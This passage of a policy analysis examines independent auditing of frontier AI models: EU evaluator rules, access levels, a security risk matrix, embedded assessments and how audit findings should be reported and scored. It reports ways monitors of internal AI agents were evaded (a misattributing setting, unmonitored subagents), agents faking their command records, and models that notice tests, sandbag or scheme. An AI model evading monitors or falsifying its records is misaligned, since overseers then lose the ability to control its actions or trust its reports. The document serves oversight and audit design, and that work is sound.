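Outside evaluators do more of the regular work. Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them for "systemic risks". They can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the Code calls for independent external evaluators. Its main list of systemic risks covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code makes exceptions, including when a developer has searched properly and failed to find a qualified evaluator. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but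 a developer might qualify for it by offering terms that evaluators are unlikely to accept.

The exception makes it important to decide who counts as qualified. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited organisations to discuss what outside evaluators should have to show under the Code. Nineteen took part in a workshop the following month. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reported on 21 October that the AI Office had proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants were broadly positive but raised some concerns, and the AI Office may still change its views.

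Scores are more flexible than a licence. A small laboratory with excellent virologists and one questionable funding tie could receive a high score for skill and a lower one for independence, and a developer could weigh both. A single overall score would hide that difference, and could also hide the difference between an auditor's skill in biology and its skill in hacking. The AI Office should therefore score each field separately.

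### National institutes and their borders

Britain's AISI has more practical experience of testing than most regulators, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. It depends on agreements with developers. Other governments can interfere with these agreements, as the American block on foreign testers showed, so a developer that wants to cooperate with AISI could still have to refuse.

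Government auditors have conflicts of interest too. The government that tests Calder's model might also want to buy it, use its hacking abilities for espionage, or help a national company beat foreign rivals. It could keep a bad result secret for reasons unrelated to public safety. An institute with its own budget, a director ministers can't easily dismiss, and a legal duty to publish at least its conclusions would be better protected from such pressure. Another country's institute could also repeat some of the tests, if it had access.

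AISI already compares methods with its counterparts in an international network, but the network can't order a company to do anything. There is some political support for going further. Jefferson Public Radio reported that nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that medium-sized countries could work with California and use their combined economic weight to persuade the largest AI companies to follow such guidelines. O'Shaughnessy thinks it will be very difficult to build an international framework until the United States has a domestic one.

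National rules can conflict even when every country wants audits. Manheim and colleagues warn that inconsistent national standards in medicine have duplicated work and harmed patients, especially in poorer countries. AI rules already differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while Illinois sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher. Calder might therefore need outside evaluators in Europe for a model that doesn't count as a frontier model in Illinois.

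A government that controls access to a large market can settle such a conflict, as the United States did in financial auditing. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting audit firms in China. In 2020, Congress passed a law threatening to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if this continued, and the PCAOB obtained access in 2022. The EU could use access to its market in a similar way. A small country acting alone probably couldn't, because a developer might stop selling there.

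### How the three forms compare

| | Private overseer like the PCAOB | State licensing or registration | Government as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Would need a new national law in the United States | Exists in Illinois and California, with the main duties starting in 2028 and 2029 | Exists in the EU; AISI relies on agreements |
| Funding | A compulsory fee on developers | Registration fees and state budgets; developers pay their auditors | Public budgets, perhaps with industry fees |
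| Power to compel access | Strong over auditors' files, weaker over developers | Illinois requires developers to open their records to auditors; California's two laws do not | Strong in the EU, none at AISI |
| Ability to assign auditors | The PCAOB has none, but a law could grant it | None; developers choose | Can send its own staff; the EU can also appoint outside experts |
| Coverage of domains | Any field in which it can hire inspectors | Catastrophic risks in Illinois; in California, whatever state law requires companies to control | Best for weapons and hacking; child safety and company governance may get less attention |
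| Speed | About a year from law to first inspections for the PCAOB; probably longer for AI | About 18 months in Illinois and more than two years for California's registry | Fast where staff and access already exist |
| Risk of capture | Inspectors take jobs with the firms they inspect; politicians control appointments | Developers choose and pay auditors, and help to shape the criteria | The government may protect national companies or its own secret uses |

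A private overseer looks best suited to supervising several specialist fields at once, because it can hire experts from each and also inspect the lead auditor, but none exists yet for AI. California's agency could grow into something similar if legislators gave it inspectors and a compulsory fee. Government testers are most useful for testing the few AI abilities too dangerous to hand to a private laboratory, and they could start with those while the rest of the system develops.

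None of these bodies would necessarily combine the findings about Calder into one conclusion. The overseer would check the auditors' work afterwards, the registry would list who may carry out audits, and a government institute would run tests in its own few fields. Under any of these systems, Calder would still need a lead auditor to look for gaps between the fields.

Government testing would make that job harder in one respect. If an institute tests the unfiltered model for biological weapons and classifies the details, the lead auditor may receive only one sentence reporting that the result was below the threshold, which isn't enough to judge whether the work was adequate. The lead could ask the institute to clear one of the lead's own biologists to read the file. If the institute refused, the lead should attribute the conclusion to the institute and tell Calder's board that the lead could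 not check it.

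## How much access auditors get, and under what security rules

Somebody has to decide what the auditors may see in Calder's audit, whoever coordinates it. Auditors complain that limited access makes their conclusions close to worthless, because a team that can only question the model for a few days will miss anything that takes longer or deeper work to find. Developers reply that each additional person or tool creates another way for trade secrets or the model itself to leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks and evaluators then lack the information they need.

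The auditors overstate their case a little, because limited access is enough to disprove a claim and mainly weakens findings of no problems. If the biology auditor gets dangerous help from the model on the second day, Calder's claim has failed, and more access would not change that.

How worried the developers should be depends largely on where the material goes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 Calder employees can already reach sensitive material, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking some of it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 33.0%. Twenty auditors who are just as careful would raise it to 34.3%. But if the auditors took the material home to five organisations, and each organisation's network had a 2% chance of a break-in, they would add a separate risk of almost 10%:

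1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

On these numbers, Calder should worry more about copies leaving its building than about the number of auditors inside it.

### What each access level offers

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how deeply auditors can access the model, how much information they get about it, and how long they have access. These levels are easy to confuse with the AALs, which measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A careless audit could deserve little confidence even if the auditor had AL3 access.

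At AL1, the evaluator gets black-box access, checkpoints from different points in training, the model's written-out reasoning, the ability to turn safety filters on and off, and a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests. Calder would disclose which dangerous topics it kept in the training data and which it excluded. It would also report what safeguards it uses, how well they perform, and whether its own tests had produced conflicting results. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days, which is more than many evaluators have had. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week.

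With AL1 access, Calder's biology auditor could support a claim such as "a competent team tried for a month and found no serious help", but couldn't rule out abilities that simple questioning doesn't reveal.

AL2 adds gray-box access, which lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on data the evaluator chooses) and see how the safety filters respond to each prompt. Calder would also explain how it connects the model to tools and how it ran its own tests. The minimum time is still 20 business days.

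The evaluator also gets log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. These can save a great deal of testing. Suppose that the model gives a particular dangerous answer, such as the name of one chemical, once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with AL1 access would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95

An evaluator with AL2 access can calculate the probability directly. If the answer is three tokens long, and the model would choose them with probabilities of 5%, 4% and 5%, the probability of the whole answer is:

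0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.0001

This only works for answers that the evaluator can write down in advance, and a model could phrase a long plan in too many ways to list. Log-probabilities can also help a competitor, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

Somebody who steals Calder's weights can retrain the model to be more dangerous, and an auditor can estimate how far the thief would get by fine-tuning the model themselves. With AL2, the auditor could therefore support a claim about what the model can do after a serious attempt to draw out its abilities.

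At AL3, the evaluator can inspect and change the numbers the model computes as it runs, and can choose what to reward in further training. Calder would provide a detailed breakdown of its training data, its full internal test reports and the exact thresholds of its filters. The evaluator gets more than 20 business days. This level is best suited to checking claims that the model has no hidden problems, such as a backdoor (a secret trigger for harmful behaviour) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). When the proposal appeared in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no pilot in which outside evaluators had white-box access to a closed model. The evidence that such access helps comes from models with public weights.

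They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for larger ones or when the decision to release depends on the result. This advice is somewhat circular, because a developer may need the evaluation to find out how large the jump is. Calder could start at AL1 and agree in advance which results would trigger deeper access. But if its board's release decision will depend on the audit, Calder already meets the authors' criterion for AL3.

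Papers also define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues put the model's raw reasoning in AL1. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put it in AL2, and Brundage and colleagues treat it as part of gray-box access. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore lead to a dispute over whether auditors may see the raw reasoning. Calder's contracts should list the specific tools and documents that auditors will get.

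None of the three levels would help much in checking the theft claim. Charnock and colleagues designed them for testing what a model can do, but the security auditor mainly needs to see Calder's servers, access records and staff.

### The access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues developed their account of the security risks with 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. They set out seven categories of risk:

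- Model theft, by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how a developer builds its models to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor or removing a safety control.
- Safety bypass, in which somebody tricks an unchanged model into ignoring its safeguards.
- Accidental exposure, such as leaving a confidential file on an open server.
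- Credential compromise, in which an attacker steals an evaluator's password or access key.
- Access persistence, in which an evaluator's access continues after the work has ended and somebody exploits it.

The matrix lists weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, in its own column as a possible outcome of the other risks. It rates eight types of access against weaponisation and each of those risks.

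| Type of access | What it includes | High ratings | Medium ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and outputs | Answers, reasoning, refusals | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence |
| Reading the model's internals | Weights, activations, architecture | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, credentials |
| Changing the model's internals | Fine-tuning, edits to weights or safety controls | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials |
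| Configuration | System prompts and other settings | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence |
| Training data | Samples, sources, methods | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials |
| Evaluation data and results | Test results, known weaknesses | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, credentials |
| Tools and connections | Running code, network access, access keys | Persistence | Safety bypass |
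| Computing infrastructure | Servers, hardware, network details | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access. It doesn't measure how likely the attack is, or how much more an auditor could do than a member of the public. For instance, questions and outputs get a high rating for safety bypass, but every customer of a public chatbot can try to trick it. Calder should ask what an auditor's access adds to what outsiders already have. Access to a version without safeguards adds a lot, while access to the finished app may add almost nothing.

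The ratings are based on expert judgement, published research and public incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are still hypothetical. The example closest to an audit is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers with few restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason not to send weights to evaluators, but a weak reason to keep them from using a model that stays on the developer's servers.

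Hurel and colleagues list access keys under tools and connections, and elsewhere link that type of access to stolen credentials, but they don't rate this combination in the matrix. They name questions and evaluation results as the types with the lowest overall risk, although configuration is the only type without a high rating.

The disagreement over fine-tuning is more important. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks and think developers could offer it now. Hurel and colleagues place fine-tuning in the type of access they consider riskiest, the power to change a model's internals. Having the auditor fine-tune a sealed copy would resolve much of this conflict, since changes to the copy couldn't affect the public model. Someone could still steal the copy, which might be more dangerous than the original, so Calder should delete it afterwards and keep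 only the instructions for recreating it.

### What the security controls cost the audit

The usual controls make leaks less likely, but most of them also give the developer some power over the auditor.

Auditors go through vetting before the work and may face a cooling-off period after it, as in OpenAI's pilot. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites precedents in other fields. Countries can refuse individual nuclear inspectors, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. With strict enough rules, an outside evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs at short notice. But the developer should have to give a reason for each rejection, so that it can't quietly exclude a critic.

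Having auditors work in a room on site keeps material from spreading to many networks. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its relevant systems but not change them. Remote evaluators often need access keys sent over the internet, and stolen keys are among the most common ways attackers get into an organisation. Working on site is harder for a small nonprofit on another continent, and a biology team can't bring its laboratory.

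Auditors may have to hand in their phones, work on the developer's laptops, and let a lawyer check their notes before the notes leave the building. These rules make it harder to take confidential information out, but they could also let the developer read findings before the auditor is ready to share them. To prevent this, an independent custodian could hold the notes.

Logging records what each auditor opened and when, which helps trace a leak. It also shows the developer what the auditor suspects. If Calder's release manager learns that the security team has just opened the March access records, the manager can prepare an explanation before the interview. People under examination should therefore not read the logs.

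Splitting sensitive material among team members limits how much any one person could leak. For example, one auditor might read the training data while another studies the filters. But then neither may notice that a topic missing from the filters is common in the data, so at least one person, probably from the lead auditor, needs permission to see both.

Rules on test data have to protect both the developer, who doesn't want transcripts of dangerous answers on an auditor's laptop, and the auditor, who doesn't want the developer to train on its questions. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure storage, limits on how long evaluators keep transcripts, and a duty to destroy data. But if everything were destroyed, an inspector couldn't check the audit later, so it is safer to lock the working papers away where neither side can alter them. In February 2026, METR published its approach to protecting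 confidential information, which developers can check before they sign.

Incident reporting covers leaks and dangerous discoveries. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about a newly found dangerous ability within an agreed number of hours. Developers should have a similar duty to auditors, because an auditor whose access key has leaked through the developer's systems needs to know quickly.

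In their list of controls, developers are responsible for all the technical measures, and developers and evaluators share responsibility for the contractual ones. The list has no entry for model manipulation, although it recommends sealed environments for fine-tuning. It also doesn't separate the duties of a lead auditor from those of its subcontractors, so Calder and its lead would have to add their own rules about what each specialist may share.

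Hurel and colleagues propose shared governance in three parts. First, developers, evaluators and policymakers would agree on common terms for levels of access and match those levels to the purposes of evaluations. They would then develop shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, with help from cybersecurity specialists. Finally, they would collect data on incidents and on how well the controls work, and use it to revise the matrix. The last part matters most for the argument between auditors and developers, because neither side has had much data.

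### Seven questions about embedded assessments

The paper on embedded assessments comes mainly from GovAI, which researches how to govern AI. Three of its authors, including Charnock, also worked on the access levels, so the two proposals are not independent. The paper breaks down the deeper access that developers promised in September 2026 into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
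|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least all three, and more areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously; flexible periods are a stopgap |
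| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow rights to redact |
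| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body; eventually a government if these fail |

The developer would have to give evaluators anything else they asked for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. It would also publish a plan for responding to their recommendations and report on its progress.

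The best evidence for this sort of access comes from a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misidentify the source of an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed the work of subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, and basic tricks worked against the monitors even when they were given a warning about the attack.

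A remote team with black-box access would have had little chance of finding that setting. The Frontier Model Forum says developers' own teams know their systems deeply, and METR's experience suggests that outsiders need some of that knowledge too. Still, this evidence comes from one person at one company, and flaws may be unusually easy to find in monitoring.

With access during training, auditors could find problems that disappear later. The share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of its training. A model may also stop writing down such thoughts while still acting on them, and an auditor who sees only the final version would miss the change.

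Continuous assessment would require 72 full-time specialists if six developers each hosted four people in each of the three areas, and Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to have to take staff away from other work. Evaluators who stay for years may also start to see the developer's staff as colleagues. Rotating one or two people at a time would reduce this risk without losing everything the team had learned.

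Developers also worry that an auditor's records could become evidence in a lawsuit, as happened when an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues mention that contracts could let developers withdraw from an audit before its findings come out. This would be a serious mistake if the withdrawal stayed secret, because the public would then see only the audits that went well. An auditor should at least be free to announce that the developer withdrew.

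The three recommended areas concern how a developer uses AI internally, so they don't match Calder's four claims. Charnock and colleagues see the protection of weights as a possible extension. Embedding auditors makes most sense for that claim because the evidence is inside the company. The cyber and biology teams could do much of their work through a secure connection to a version of the model without safeguards. The child-safety team mainly needs the finished product, but it may have to visit the company to study usage records.

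### Access needs computing power, and still has to produce evidence

The employee-like access that METR asked for in October 2026 is close to what GovAI recommends. Experiments on unreleased models use a lot of computing power. METR and Redwood Research mostly read records when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, but the investigation still covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000, according to Charnock and colleagues. That would use up most or all of the budget that Brundage and colleagues suggest for an entire AAL-1 audit.

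A contract that gives auditors access to a model but no computing budget may give them very little useful access. Calder could promise each team a fixed amount of computing power and let the lead auditor move unused amounts between teams. The team that runs long cyberattacks will probably need far more than the team that interviews managers.

Generous access lets an auditor collect evidence, but the developer's records may be incomplete or wrong. An auditor who reads and believes every file can therefore still misunderstand part of what happened. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to fake the record of the commands they ran, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

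Summary figures can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. Even if the figure was accurate, the unmonitored part included the activity that mattered most, since the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the attack.

An auditor turns access into evidence by choosing what to check and recording the result. Suppose Calder has 2,000 records of people opening the folder that holds the weights, and in 20 of them the person had no good reason to open it. A random sample of 40 records would include at least one of those 20 about a third of the time, and a random sample of 300 would do so about 96% of the time. If Calder picked the sample, the auditor could conclude almost nothing from a clean result, however long it had spent on site. The audit report should therefore state who chose the sample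 and how, as well as what access the auditor had.

### A common rulebook for Calder

The rules below illustrate how one set of terms could cover all of Calder's auditors. The deadlines are guesses that a pilot could improve.

1. These rules apply to the lead auditor, every specialist auditor and every subcontractor.
2. Calder vets each person once, for all domains, within ten business days. It may reject someone only for a stated security risk or conflict of interest.
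3. Auditors examine confidential material in one secure workspace, on Calder's devices. Each team has its own locked area, and the lead auditor can open all of them except where the law forbids it.
4. Each team starts with the permissions in the table below and may ask for more at any time.
5. Each team gets at least 20 business days and an agreed computing budget. A day on which the promised access doesn't work doesn't count.
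6. Calder may not train on the auditors' questions. Answer keys never enter Calder's systems.
7. Calder's security staff log every session. They may not show the logs to anyone whose work the auditors are examining.
8. The lead auditor keeps a log of every request that Calder refuses, delays or narrows, with Calder's reason and the effect on the conclusions. The public report includes this log, without sensitive details.
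9. Calder answers each request within two business days. If the lead auditor disagrees with the answer, an arbitrator whom both sides chose at the start decides within five more. If a dispute is still open when the report is due, the report names the claim that it affects.
10. Each side reports a suspected leak to the other within 24 hours. Auditors report a dangerous discovery to Calder's head of security and its board on the same day.
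11. Calder closes every account on the last day, and the lead auditor checks that it has. An independent custodian keeps the working papers.

| Team | Access to the model | Access to records and staff | Special limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Version without safeguards, with tools and long running times | Results of Calder's cyber tests and the staff who ran them | Simulated networks with no route to the internet |
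| Biology | Version without safeguards; fine-tuning on a sealed copy | Dangerous topics in the training data; Calder's biology tests | Only named people see hazardous results |
| Theft of the model | None at first | Server settings, access records, interviews, permission to attempt break-ins | No copies of security details leave the workspace |
| Child safety | The finished product with the settings a child would have | Abuse reports, safety staff, samples of conversations without names | No test that could produce illegal material without legal authorisation |

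Vetting everyone once means Calder doesn't have to repeat the checks for each contract, and a subcontractor who works for two teams doesn't have to go through them twice. Each team has separate permissions because the biology team has no reason to see server settings and the security team has no reason to see children's conversations.

The refusal log works best if the lead auditor keeps it, because a single list can reveal a pattern that no specialist would notice. Suppose Calder refuses the cyber team's request for logs, the security team's request for access records and the biology team's request for a checkpoint, all from March. The lead would see that the three refusals involve the same month and would want to know what happened then.

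The rulebook has weaknesses. Because the teams share a single workspace, an intruder might reach four teams' material at once. The dispute process can take seven business days, more than a third of a 20-day audit, so teams should make their most important requests before testing starts. Calder also controls the devices, so the auditors would have to trust that it isn't reading their notes. An outside technician could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by inspecting a few of the devices without warning.

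### What data from pilots would settle

Auditors and developers disagree partly about facts that pilots could measure, such as how much deeper access improves the findings. Calder could ask someone outside both teams to plant 20 flaws in a test copy of its model and monitoring system. One team would then look for them with AL1 access, and an equally skilled team would look with AL3 access and free use of the monitoring system. If the first team found 6 and the second found 14, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if access made no difference. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so auditors should also record the least access they would have needed for each real finding.

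Measuring how often audits cause leaks would take much longer. If 30 embedded assessments took place without a leak, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would still be 9.5% per assessment. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 assessments without a leak. Developers and evaluators would learn faster by counting near misses, such as accounts that stayed open after an audit or files sent to the wrong person. They could also plant harmless decoy documents and see whether any turn up outside the company.

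Pilots should also record how much time and money they take and which access requests developers refuse. If Calder's engineers spent 60 hours supporting a team that found two serious flaws, other developers could judge whether the findings justified the time. The refusal logs would show how often developers cited security, and an arbitrator could check a sample to see how often security justified the refusal.

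Some of this reporting has begun. In the report on its early 2026 review of four developers, METR says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If every pilot published a similar statement, along with a list of its refused requests and near misses, developers and auditors would soon have much better evidence about which kinds of access are worth the risk.

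## What the report should tell executives

Calder's auditors may work for months, but its chief executive might have only one afternoon to read their findings. The audit report should therefore start with the decision the chief executive has to make, which is whether to release the model, release it with conditions, delay the release, or restrict how Calder's own staff use the model.

| Decision | When the findings point to it | What the executive needs to know |
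|---|---|---|
| Release | The evidence supports every important claim, and the gaps in the evidence are minor | Which changes would make the conclusions lapse |
| Release with conditions | A specific measure would contain the problem, such as limiting a feature to adults | Who puts the measure in place, and how the auditors will check that it works |
| Delay | Nobody can contain a serious problem in time, or more testing could fill a serious gap | What has to happen first, and how long it will take |
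| Restrict internal use | The danger exists before release | Which staff keep access, for what work, and who watches them |

People easily forget the last option. Delaying release keeps the model away from customers, but hundreds of employees may already be using it, often with fewer safeguards, and a thief can copy an unreleased model. Calder may need to delay release and restrict internal access at the same time.

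The choice usually comes up more than once. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at AVERI, told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides whether to release a system. A bare "fail" is of little use in such a cycle because Calder's engineers need to know what result would change the auditors' conclusion.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends clear accountability for decisions based on assessment results. At Calder, the chief executive could make the decision and the board could overrule it. Anyone who went against the auditors' recommendation would have to write down why. The auditors shouldn't make the decision, because at the next audit they would be judging the results of their own choice.

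Homewood and colleagues set out three ways for a company to respond when a review finds that it has broken its own safety framework. It could carry on as before, hold back certain actions until it complies in key areas, or hold them back until it complies everywhere. Even their most thorough approach requires compliance only in the key areas. That seems right, since a missing training certificate is a poor reason to delay a release. But Calder has to choose the key areas before it sees the results. Otherwise, it may respond to a bad finding by deciding that the area isn't key.

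### Six parts and three versions

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to have six parts:

- The scope lists the risks that the auditors examined and anything they left out, with the reason, such as a lack of resources or refused access.
- The assurance level tells readers how much confidence the conclusions deserve.
- The conclusions include any reservations the auditors had.
- The reasoning explains each conclusion well enough for another auditor with the full report and the same access to repeat the key steps.
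- The recommendations cover how to fix what the auditors found.
- The documentation contains the detailed analysis, as far as confidentiality allows.

An executive will probably turn straight to the conclusions and may miss limits that are stated elsewhere. For example, "We found no serious help with biological weapons" is reassuring to a reader who hasn't seen in the scope section that the team had four days. The auditors could avoid this by putting the most important limit in the same sentence as the conclusion.

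The list also leaves out what the developer will do next. The final version can include the developer's objections where appropriate, but each recommendation needs a deadline and a person responsible for carrying it out. Calder should set the deadline and name the person, because the auditors can't assign work to its staff.

Under the same proposal, the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators get the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public gets a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The company could publish this summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. Homewood and colleagues would have employees sign confidentiality agreements before reading the redacted version. They would also send a detailed report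 to bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on that company's board.

The versions can differ in detail, but they must reach the same conclusions. Suppose testers copied Calder's weights using a contractor's account on a backup server. The board needs to know all of this. Employees could read that an ordinary account was enough, and the public could read that Calder's defences would not stop a criminal gang. Calder might reasonably ask for a few weeks to fix the server before the public summary comes out, but it should not get to replace the finding with a sentence about its "ongoing investment in security".

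The auditor's statement that the summary is fair matters because a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, Calder could accurately list four good findings and leave out a fifth that was bad.

### One conclusion for each claim

Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluations, published on 30 September 2026, centre on specific claims and public reporting, and its pilot at OpenAI follows this design. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess the four claims about subversion in two stages and publish two reports, one on what the training process rewards and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each report will cover Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

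A separate finding on each claim is more useful to an executive than a general verdict such as "low risk of subversion". If the evidence supports three claims and undermines the fourth, the executive knows what to fix. Separate findings also make it easier to see how one claim depends on another. For example, OpenAI claims that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that it could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If the second claim is false, a log that shows no attempts is weak evidence for the first.

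Suppose that before anyone looks at the logs, there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion. If monitoring catches 90% of attempts and the logs are clean, the chance falls to about 1%:

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

If monitoring catches only 20%, the chance is still about 8%. What a clean log means therefore depends heavily on how much monitoring catches, so the auditor should report the two claims side by side.

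In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI also asks for reports to state which claim a test was designed to examine and the evidence that the result is valid. It sorts the claims into what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds up, and how models compare. Comparisons are the easiest to misread. For example, Apollo Research reported on its *Scheming research* page in July 2026 that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with, which included recent OpenAI models.

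That finding is useful to an executive who is already comfortable with the older models, but it doesn't show that either generation is safe. Small increases can also accumulate. If each new model could be 20% riskier than the last without counting as "substantially" riskier, the fifth new model could be about 2.5 times as risky as the original (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49). Calder's auditors should compare each model with a fixed criterion as well as with its predecessor.

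Claim-by-claim reporting can also leave gaps, because a developer can omit a difficult claim or word it narrowly. The lead auditor therefore has to add any missing field, which in Calder's case is unintended behaviour.

### Four opinions from financial auditing

Specialists also need a common way to express a conclusion. Financial auditors choose between four opinions, depending on whether they found errors or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the problem is confined to one area or affects the accounts as a whole.

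| Opinion | In a financial audit | In Calder's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The evidence supports the claim about cyberattacks |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a specific error, or a specific area that the auditor could not check | Minors can use the model safely, except in long conversations about self-harm |
| Adverse | Errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading | Ordinary thieves could copy the weights |
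| No opinion | The auditor could not get enough evidence to judge the accounts as a whole | Nobody had legal authorisation to test whether the model produces illegal images |

These opinions would let a virologist and a network tester report in the same form even though they measure different things. They also show whether auditors found a problem or were unable to look for one, which a traffic-light colour usually doesn't.

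People may mistake a clean opinion for a finding that the system is safe. A company can lose money every year and still get a clean opinion if its accounts report the losses correctly. Similarly, an auditor could give a clean opinion on the claim that amateurs cannot steal Calder's model, even though a foreign intelligence service might steal it easily. The report should therefore always state the opinion next to the claim it covers.

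Refused access is harder to handle. When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make "adverse inferences", which means assuming that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. They cite international and American standards for financial auditors, but under those standards missing evidence normally leads to a qualified opinion or no opinion. An adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong.

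It seems better to keep the auditors' conclusion separate from its consequence for Calder. If the auditors can't reach a conclusion because Calder withholds logs, they should say so. Calder's release rule can then treat "no opinion" on a dangerous ability as a failure. Otherwise, Calder would do better to hide a bad result than to show it.

### The dispute over a single score

Some readers will reasonably want one score for the whole audit. A board can follow one number over time, and a customer or insurer can set a minimum. Executives will combine the results from the five fields in their heads anyway, and outsiders can at least criticise a published formula.

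The main objection to a single overall score is that the fields have no common unit. Somebody has to decide how heavily to weigh a stolen model against a child getting harmful advice, and testing can't settle that. An average also lets a good result in one field cancel out a bad one in another.

Suppose each of Calder's teams scores its field out of 100, and Calder will release the model if the average is at least 75.

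| Field | Score | Most serious finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 90 | The model got part of the way into a defended test network |
| Biology | 88 | The filters miss a few questions in rare languages |
| Theft of the model | 30 | Testers copied the weights with a contractor's account |
| Child safety | 92 | Answers about self-harm get worse in long conversations |
| Unintended behaviour | 90 | The model sometimes deletes temporary files without asking |
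| Average | 78 | |

Calder passes by three points although almost anyone with a contractor's password could steal the model. If Calder lowered the weight of theft to 10% and gave each of the other fields 22.5%, its score would rise to 84. The average also doesn't reflect that theft would undo the filters behind biology's score of 88.

A different formula helps only a little. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, gives more weight to a low score. Calder would get about 72 and fail. But if the theft score rose from 30 to 40, the geometric mean would be about 77, and Calder would pass with a security problem almost as bad.

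Under a blocking rule, any critical finding stops approval. The theft finding would block Calder's release until someone fixed the problem, even if the child-safety score improved. The rule would also give Calder a reason to spend its money on the weakest field.

A single overall grade can work if the weakest field limits it. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars, publishes one overall rating, but a car must reach a minimum in every area to earn a given number of stars. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies both overall and in separate fields. In its July 2025 index, the best overall grade was a C+, although no company scored above a D for its planning against existential risks.

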